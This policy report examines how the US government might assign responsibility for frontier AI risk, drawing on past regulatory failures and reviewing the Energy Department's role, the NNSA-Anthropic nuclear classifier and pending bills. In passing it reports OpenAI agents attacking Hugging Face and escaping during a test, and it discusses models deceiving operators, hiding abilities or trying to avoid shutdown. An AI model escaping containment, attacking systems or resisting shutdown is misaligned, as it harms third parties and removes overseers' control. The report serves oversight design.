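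A useful first agreement between the US and China could therefore be modest. Each government would give the other a single emergency contact for AI incidents and require its own developers to report AI escapes to that contact. China could probably impose this requirement quickly, while the US would need an act of Congress.

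## Are risks with one owner managed better than shared ones?

No government has made one body fully responsible for frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether that would make the technology safer. Finance, offshore drilling and disaster relief provide some indirect evidence. The insurer AIG and the British bank Northern Rock failed while several authorities shared responsibility for supervising them. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the botched response to Hurricane Katrina each happened after the US government had combined several jobs in one organization.

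Official inquiries examined all four failures. The cases can show what went wrong and whether a different structure would have helped. But governments hold inquiries after disasters and rarely when nothing has gone wrong, so we can't use these cases to judge which arrangement fails more often.

### AIG picked its supervisor

AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay a debt. When the American housing market collapsed, AIG owed far more on these contracts than it could pay. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

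State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, but federal law barred them from regulating the swaps, which worked much like insurance. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, supervised the whole company because AIG owned a savings bank. That bank held $1.1 billion in assets, according to OTS (2010), while Financial Products was a $119 billion company.

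The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had deliberately chosen a weak regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to Insurance Journal (2011). The commission found that the OTS was unable to supervise such a large and complicated company, missed the danger in its credit default swaps, and didn't understand that it was also responsible for overseeing AIG's Financial Products unit.

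But the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Targeted Review* (2007) shows that the agency did examine risk management at Financial Products, from April to July of that year. In March 2008, six months before the rescue, the agency warned AIG that the company's oversight of the subsidiary lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity", according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). So AIG had a supervisor with authority over the whole company, but the supervisor didn't understand the subsidiary's risks until very late.

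Having one recognized supervisor may even have made things worse. The OTS had lobbied European officials to accept it as an international supervisor. According to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job*, their approval let companies like AIG avoid direct scrutiny by Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which knew much more about financial markets and had publicly raised concerns about credit derivatives.

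Divided responsibility still did damage because it let AIG choose a weak supervisor and kept the states from intervening. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), but that left another gap. By July 2012, AIG's non-insurance financial business had gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the bailout's inspector general.

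### Three authorities and a bank run

The FSA did badly with Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. That funding became scarce in August 2007. On September 14 customers began lining up to withdraw their savings, starting the first British bank run since Victorian times. Three authorities shared responsibility. The FSA supervised banks, the Bank of England could make emergency loans, and the Treasury controlled public money.

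The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, which members of Parliament published in January 2008, mainly blamed the bank's directors for a "reckless business model". It also found that the FSA had systematically failed as a supervisor. The FSA admitted "supervisory failings", according to *FSA replies to Treasury’s allegations of failure*. The FSA alone was responsible for supervising the bank, so shared responsibility doesn't explain these failings.

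Sharing responsibility mattered more once Northern Rock was in trouble. The authorities took days to finalize and announce a rescue loan that the committee thought they should have announced within hours. They also hadn't planned for the government guarantee of deposits that eventually stopped the run. The committee found no clear leadership among the three authorities. Even after public money was at risk, the Treasury considered Northern Rock responsible for finding its own buyer, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

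The three authorities had some warning of these problems. They had rehearsed a bank failure in 2004 and found gaps in the law, and in February 2007 the Treasury Committee had questioned all three about how they worked together. After the run, the committee still had to recommend basic legal powers for dealing with a failing bank.

The committee wanted to keep the three-way system but give those powers to a single authority. It didn't want that authority to be the FSA, because it saw value in "creative tension" between a bank's supervisor and the body that would step in if the bank failed. In a later report, it called the government's first reforms "largely cosmetic" and complained that responsibility for financial stability had gone from nobody to many bodies, according to MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*.

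### The agency that sold, taxed and policed drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and enforced safety rules. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil spilled into the sea.

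The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Its co-chairs also blamed the government, telling Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) that pressure for revenue and quick permits had often pushed the Minerals Management Service to put both ahead of safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear reactors and regulating their safety.

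Carrigan challenges this explanation in *Reform in Real Time*. MMS's revenue collectors worked in Colorado, far from the safety staff near the Gulf, and the two groups had so little contact that investigators criticized them for not sharing data. Before 1982, two agencies divided the offshore work, and a congressional committee blamed that arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The government created MMS partly to fix those problems.

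Carrigan's evidence weakens the idea that tax collection corrupted safety enforcement. It does less to weaken the same idea about leasing, because leasing and safety staff worked closely together, so pressure to open more seabed could easily have affected both. Carrigan also shows how little Congress cared about safety. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS testified at 22 hearings that included a substantial discussion of offshore regulation. In the next 14 years there was one hearing on regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. A separate safety agency would have depended on the same Congress for money.

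MMS also lacked expertise. No federal rule specified how to run the pressure test that the rig's crew misread before the explosion. One federal employee thought the industry had ten times MMS's expertise in containing a deepwater spill, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). When senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the containment effort, both said they would hire a major oil company.

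The Interior Department split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Graham and Reilly thought the first stage of the split did not go far enough, because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. They wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency, paid for by industry fees and led by someone with a fixed term. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and a task force counted 49 ways they still depended on each other.

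In July 2026 the Interior Department merged leasing and safety again, leaving revenue separate. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by arguing that company failures, not MMS's organization, were the main root causes of the disaster. That is a fair account of the immediate causes, but it omits the commission's call for an independent safety agency. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports former investigators' warnings that the merger could weaken safety oversight. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, undoing it may not change much either. A more serious problem may be that both bureaus have lost scores of employees, as *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports.

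### FEMA before and after the merger

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a better comparison, because it failed and then recovered without changing its place in government. It was an independent agency when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and it performed so badly that reviewers called it "a patient in triage". President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, to lead it. Later studies praised FEMA as an example of how to turn an agency around.

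In 2003 FEMA and 21 other agencies became part of the Department of Homeland Security. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed FEMA in August 2005. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's inquiry, found no evidence that the move into the department was itself a problem. It blamed weak leadership and a shortage of money and staff. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little relevant experience before joining the agency, and 15 to 20 percent of its jobs were vacant. Its national response teams had shrunk from at least 125 members each to about 25, and the team that went to New Orleans had never trained together.

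The Coast Guard supports the Senate's conclusion. It had joined the same department, and it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina.

Still, the Senate chapter may understate the harm the merger did to FEMA. Brown testified that the department had taken $77.9 million from FEMA over three years, though the department's finance chief admitted to only $25 million. In January 2004 the department also took away FEMA's grants for helping states prepare, and FEMA lost much of its influence over their plans. The Senate investigators called separating preparation from response a mistake. The department didn't remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work until October 2005, too late to have affected the response to Katrina.

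*A Failure of Initiative*, the House inquiry, gives an example of what could go wrong. New Orleans's homeland security director had asked to use a federal grant to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. He didn't get them and blamed rules that tied the money to terrorism. Department officials replied that the grants had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment useful in any disaster.

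An independent FEMA would have been harder for the department to take resources from. But it could still have had a poor director and too little money, as it did in 1992.

### The case for leaving AI with many agencies

Before each of these disasters, one body was already responsible for a central part of preventing it or preparing for it, so a clear assignment wasn't enough. The clearest harm from sharing responsibility was that it left gaps in the oversight of AIG and slowed decisions once Northern Rock was in trouble.

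The case for sharing responsibility is also stronger for AI than for banking, because the same model may help diagnose a patient, approve a loan and control a drone. Food and Drug Administration staff know how a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone, and bank supervisors know how a bad lending decision can spread losses. A single AI agency would have to recruit people with this knowledge or make decisions without it.

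A single agency is also easier for companies and politicians to influence. Developers could hire away its best people, and a president who disliked its findings would have only one director to replace. With several agencies, a company would have to win over all of them. That protection fails if the company can choose its supervisor, as AIG could, because it then needs only one weak agency.

The most serious objection to a single owner is that it could abuse its power, especially if it is a security agency. Just Security describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials use their control over access to something important to reward allies and punish enemies. Its main example is the June 2026 order, with its "trusted partners", and it argues that making the order's process mandatory would only entrench this kind of control. An agency with secret criteria and a legal veto could decide which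 companies and political groups get to use the best AI.

But the June order already divides the work among several agencies, and the danger exists anyway. Splitting a job among officials who all answer to the president does little to limit the president's power. Published rules, appeals to a court and reports to Congress would limit it more, and they can apply to one agency as easily as to several.

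### What sector regulators can't see

Sector regulators see how their industry uses a model but not everything the model can do. A bank supervisor can ask how a bank uses AI to approve loans, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model can help design a virus, and no laboratory to test this. AIG's state supervisors were in a similar position. They could inspect its insurance companies while the danger grew in another subsidiary.

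Some risks also arise before a model has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test. No patient, borrower or driver was involved, so even excellent regulators of medicine, banking and cars would have had no reason to be watching, and adding more regulators of the same kind wouldn't help.

This is a strong argument for making one body responsible for what happens inside AI developers, but not for giving that body control over every use of AI.

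### A rule for dividing the work

When two laboratories disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the disagreement is useful because it gives officials a reason to look again. But a developer may get contradictory orders, or none at all, if two agencies disagree about whether to stop a release.

A task needs one owner if someone has to make a final decision quickly, or if every existing agency could reasonably assume it belongs to another. Several agencies should share a task if a second opinion would catch mistakes, or if the work depends on knowledge that different agencies already have.

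| Task | One owner or several? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to delay or stop a release | One, with a right of appeal | Developers need a single, final answer |
| Receive reports of AI incidents | One, which shares them | Someone has to see the whole pattern |
| Monitor models that developers use in-house | One | No sector regulator has a reason to look |
| Prepare for an escaped model and lead efforts to control it | One, for both | Plans should come from the people who will use them |
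| Test models for dangerous abilities | Several, working independently | One tester can catch another's mistakes |
| Regulate AI in medicine, banking and transport | Existing regulators | They understand the harm in their own fields |
| Promote the AI industry | A different agency from the safety owner | Pressure for growth can weaken safety decisions |
| Check the owner's work | Several, including Congress and the courts | The owner shouldn't judge itself |

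Several independent testers would probably catch more problems than one when testing AI for loss of control. But no American agency now has a clear duty to do this testing, so each can leave it to the others. Congress would first have to give one agency the duty, money and access to do the tests. A second tester could then check its results.

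## Should the Energy Department's laboratories be the home for frontier AI risk?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to give that duty and access to the Energy Department. Their bill, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a department program that tests for loss of control.

Much of the Energy Department's work has little to do with energy, so it may be a less odd choice than its name suggests. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the warheads, while Sandia's engineers design most of the other parts.

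### What the laboratories offer

To test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear bomb, testers need to know enough about building one to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. They also need secure computers, because recording the correct answer on an ordinary one is illegal. The laboratories have people with this knowledge and secure rooms for them to work in. In June 2026 they also gained a cloud computing system for secret nuclear information, which NNSA (2026) set up with Amazon.

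The department's supercomputers are a weaker reason to give its laboratories the job. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, built to simulate nuclear weapons, was the fastest in the world when it entered the rankings in November 2024. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a tester doesn't need a machine like that. Such a machine would help most if a developer handed over a model's weights and the government wanted to run thousands of tests without the company watching.

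The department also has decades of experience with dangerous knowledge in private hands. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Government lawyers argued that the result was still restricted data, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A model that assembles a bomb design from scattered facts would raise the same problem, and the government would be just as unable to stop the information from spreading once anyone could download the model.

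### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The NNSA began evaluating Anthropic's Claude models in a Top Secret setting in April 2024. Asia Society found in June 2026 that the department and the NNSA were the only parts of the government that had run ongoing classified evaluations of frontier models.

The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how they did it:

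1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that a conversation is about making a weapon and not about, say, nuclear medicine. They kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic made up test conversations, because it didn't want to hand over its users' real ones and the NNSA couldn't hand over secrets. There were more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
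5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

Those figures are good, but the test was small and unlike real use. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so we can work out that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A true false-alarm rate of about 3 percent could still produce no false alarms in 80 prompts.

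Suppose Claude has 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 10 dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier would flag 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, for example when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second AI system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified those as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

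The best evidence for giving the department a larger role is that a secretive weapons agency gave a private company something useful without revealing the secrets behind it. But the company took part voluntarily and did most of the AI engineering. The method also works only if the developer can see conversations, so it doesn't work on an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

The laboratories have done less with other developers, at least in public. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a project to test whether GPT-4o could help people with standard biology tasks, such as growing cells. Anthropic offered its classifier method to rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, but no other company is publicly known to have had its models tested for nuclear risk in the same way.

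### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump made the Energy Department one of the government's main promoters of AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), tells the energy secretary to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

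Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported that the Genesis Mission was a $5 billion program and that the two weapons laboratories would lead 13 projects. By October 2026 there were 297 projects, and the department had just awarded $159 million to 12 of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The NNSA also used AI to help build Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle meant to show that the agency could design and test such vehicles faster and more cheaply (NNSA, 2026).

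The order requires the secretary to vet outside users and follow the rules on classified information and exports, but it gives the department no power over AI developers, whom it treats as partners. The secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, partnerships and scientific results. The report doesn't have to cover accidents or dangerous behavior by the AI agents.

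### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would change the department's relationship with developers. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as California's law. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of covered models, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. The approval requirement would protect companies from an overreaching secretary, but it could also leave dangerous models uncovered if developers learn to train them with less computing power.

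Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever it needs on request, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its model, even as a free download. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The duties would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model, which could include a startup adapting a large open-weight one.

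The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would try to break through a model's safeguards as skillfully as a real attacker, then estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, deception of a model's operators, threats to infrastructure and use as a weapon by an enemy. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The program would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

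The bill bans a model's release only if the developer hasn't taken part in the program or supplied what the secretary asked for. It sets no passing grade, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as banning release until a model meets safety criteria. A company that handed over everything could receive an alarming report and release the model the next day, and the department would have no legal power to stop it.

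If the bill had already been law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would have been a covered developer, and the department could have asked for its unreleased models. But the bill requires no incident reports, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to tell anyone about the escape, and the department couldn't have ordered the company to stop testing. Officials would at least have had a reason to look inside the company before July, which no federal agency has now.

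The bill's definition of loss of control is also a problem because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would technically qualify. The department would have to decide which failures matter, with little guidance from the bill.

### A bill without a vote

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. That referral was still its latest recorded action in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The committee oversees the Commerce Department, while a different committee oversees most of the Energy Department's work. If members of Congress prefer to give new powers to agencies they oversee, the Commerce Committee has less reason to advance a bill that would give them to the Energy Department.

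Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September, after the summer's escapes. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and Trump opposed new restrictions. The bill and its rivals had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

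By mid-November Hawley was urging Republicans to pass AI legislation before they lost their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill also provides no money. An earlier proposal, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks, according to its AGORA entry. That proposal lapsed when the previous Congress ended.

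### Can weapons scientists judge an AI agent?

Expertise in building nuclear weapons doesn't make someone good at detecting when a model is hiding its abilities. CAISI still has the government's largest group of people who do general testing of frontier models.

The department has some of the other skills it would need. Its cybersecurity office and Argonne National Laboratory use AI to find weaknesses in the power grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). This work is closer to defending a network than to measuring how well a model attacks one, but the same people could probably learn to do both. Chris Fall, CAISI's former director, used to run the department's Office of Science. The department still lacks some expertise, but money and a few years could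 narrow the gap.

### A promoter with a veto

The conflict of interest would be harder to fix. The energy secretary would judge the models of companies that the Genesis Mission needs as partners, while reporting to the president each year on how much those partnerships had achieved. Congress eventually broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a similar conflict.

The department's conflict is milder than the commission's in one way, because the commission was trying to create a new industry, whereas AI companies will sell their models with or without the department's help. Using AI every day also teaches staff how it fails. Congress could put the testers in the NNSA, which already has some legal independence from the rest of the department. But the NNSA is also an enthusiastic user of AI, and it rents its secret cloud from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, whose models the NNSA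 tests.

A related objection is that private contractors run nearly all the laboratories. A scientist at Los Alamos works for a contractor and can't order a software company to do anything. But testers don't need that power if a government official has it and must respond to their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for the June order. Research centers that work under long-term government contracts would check the evaluations, and federal agencies would make the final decision. The paper argues that the NSA shouldn't both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

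The federation suggests using centers that work for the Pentagon, partly because they don't depend on developers for money. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same legal form, but their independence would be less convincing if they were also building Genesis projects with the companies they were assessing.

### How much has to be secret?

Representative Lori Trahan wants AI safety to be the Commerce Department's job so that it isn't "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Energy Department's testing program could easily be buried that way. The bill calls for classified tests, and even the independent assessors would work in secret. Developers and Congress would get reports, but the department wouldn't have to publish anything.

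Nobody should publish a list of the nuclear questions a model answered correctly, but knowing that a model lied to its operators doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Universities, nonprofit groups and the companies themselves have done most of the research on loss of control, and they find mistakes by checking each other's work. If the Energy Department classified all its results by habit, it would lose that help in the area where it has the least experience. It could keep nuclear and some biological and cyber results secret, and publish its methods and findings on loss of control unless there was a specific reason not to.

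### What the department could own

The energy secretary could take on some of this work tomorrow. For the rest, the department would need a law.

| Risk | What the department could do now | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in its own laboratories | Take full responsibility | Nothing |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Test models by agreement; decide what counts as restricted data | Access to an unwilling developer's models; power to delay a release |
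| Biological and chemical weapons | Provide experts and run tests by agreement | The same powers, and a lasting duty to use them |
| Cyberattacks | Help protect the power grid; advise the NSA | Power to test unwilling developers' models |
| Loss of control inside companies | Do research; test models by agreement | A duty to look, access to internal models, and power to stop a dangerous test |

The Energy Department comes close to being responsible for the nuclear risks of AI. It has the expertise, and it would clearly be blamed if a chatbot taught someone to build a nuclear bomb. But it lacks a clear public duty to test private companies' models, because Trump's June memorandum replaced the one that had assigned this work. The energy secretary could publicly accept that duty without waiting for Congress, though the department would still depend on companies for access to their models.

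The case for making the Energy Department responsible for the risk of losing control of AI is much weaker. The bill would give it access and something like a duty, but no money and no power to stop a test. Congress would have to add both, and the department would have to hire most of the people it would need. It would then be building a new organization inside an old one, and the weapons laboratories' main advantage, their knowledge of nuclear secrets, would matter little.

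The department already has everything it needs to manage the AI agents in its own laboratories. The Genesis order requires it to look for places where AI can direct experiments, and even manufacturing, carried out by robots. The secretary could give one named official the power to shut those agents down, have staff outside the Genesis Mission test them, and publish how many times the agents broke their rules. If the department couldn't do this well, it would be a poor choice to supervise anyone else's agents.

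## Should Congress create a new AI agency or strengthen an existing one?

Most of the serious AI bills in Congress would give the work to the Commerce Department instead of the Energy Department. They differ on whether CAISI, or whatever replaces it there, should have any power over companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and create a new department.

Strengthening an existing agency could amount to creating a new one. CAISI is so small that a law giving it inspectors, lawyers and a veto over releases would effectively create a new regulator. Whether the agency is new matters less than who could demand information, who could stop a release, who would pay, and who would be accountable for failure.

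### Strengthening CAISI without a veto

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in June. The bill had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no action after the committee vote.

The bill would fix some of the problems CAISI had in 2026. Officials told CAISI to stay out of the White House interagency process on AI policy that spring. Under the bill, CAISI's director would take part in any such process and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. But testing would stay voluntary, and CAISI would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. No federal, state or local government could use information a developer gave CAISI to regulate the activity the information described. That would encourage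 companies to be candid, but if a developer admitted that it was struggling to control a model, no regulator could use the admission to regulate it.

The bill names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as risks to test for. CAISI could add loss of control, but wouldn't have to. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI a legal basis for promoting voluntary standards. An earlier version passed a committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

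OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on June 2, goes further by proposing that developers be required to let CAISI evaluate their most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine how companies use powerful models internally. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

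The blueprint asks for less than OpenAI did in 2023, when it openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The blueprint's duty to report safety incidents also covers only "deployed models". Read literally, that would exclude an unreleased model that escaped during a test, as happened at OpenAI a few weeks after the blueprint.

### A requirement that depends on staffing

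Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement therefore binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models on time.

Suppose a full evaluation takes ten people 30 days, the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI has 20 testers. It can finish two evaluations in that time. If three companies submit models at once, one of them can release its model without a finished evaluation. If CAISI then loses a third of its testers, as CISA lost a third of its staff, the remaining 13 can finish only one evaluation by the deadline. Staff cuts would greatly weaken the requirement without any change to the law.

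Congress could reverse the rule, so that nobody could release a covered model until CAISI had finished its review. An understaffed CAISI would then delay the whole industry. This would give companies a good reason to lobby for CAISI's budget, but it would also let a hostile administration punish a company by stalling the review of its model. A reasonable compromise would let CAISI extend the deadline once if it publicly explained the delay.

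Khan also points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward AI that improves itself. If Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI had developed tests for these, companies could face neither state nor federal rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was working.

### Private auditors

Independent auditors could do some of CAISI's work. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing risks. Each developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", certified by CAISI, to check its compliance, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop.

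The draft was a hard-won compromise. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws, and that Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support it. But overriding state laws also divided Republicans. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

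In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act. It kept the independent audits and added duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

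An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse in AI than in accounting because there are few customers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that angered one of them could lose a fifth of its possible business. CAISI could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a fund that all the developers contributed to. The auditors promised under the White House accord have no such protection. Khan suggests that, with only five laboratories to assess, government assessors might be both faster and more independent than a new private industry.

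### Testing led by the NSA

The June 2026 order comes closest to putting the NSA in charge. Congress could write that arrangement into law and give the NSA the power to demand models. The NSA could start sooner than a new agency. But its director would answer mostly to Congress's intelligence committees, in private, and its skills are poorly suited to finding out whether a developer can control its own systems.

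A bipartisan Senate bill from October would instead use the military's buying power, by having the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A developer could presumably avoid these requirements by not selling to the Pentagon.

### One release under the 2024 review bill

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended, but its text is detailed enough to show how a government veto might work.

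Suppose the bill had become law and a developer wanted to release a model in the spring of 2027.

1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed. It measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without it to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat.
2. On March 1 the office accepts the developer's written notice and results. The under secretary can open a review or let the model through.
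3. If there is a review, staff grade the results against a standard rubric. They can ask the developer for more material and consult other agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA.
4. The review has to end within 90 days, by May 30, and the developer has to hear the result within another five, by June 4.
5. The under secretary decides that the model would give hackers too much help, prohibits its release, and explains why.
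6. The developer spends two weeks improving its safeguards and asks for a second review on June 18. It gets an answer by September 21, almost seven months after the first notice.

The developer could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, would worry a large company less.

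The bill forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but it doesn't make the developer wait for the review to finish. The commerce secretary could set a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a developer could release a model the same day it sends its notice.

The bill did not cover loss of control. The under secretary could require tests only for the five risks in the first step. Evidence in the developer's records that the model had tried to avoid being shut down would not by itself be a reason to prohibit its release. The bill also covered only models that users in the United States could access, so a company could keep running a prohibited model in-house.

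### The bills of December 2026

Newer proposals are much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, had not formally joined the new one. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing.

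The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government testers inside AI companies. They would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a release that looked too dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models improved and require people to oversee that development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

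Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would do the most about loss of control, because it would let officials step in before a model had any customers. Most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. The commerce secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Other House members had proposed a similar "kill switch" in July, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

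### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

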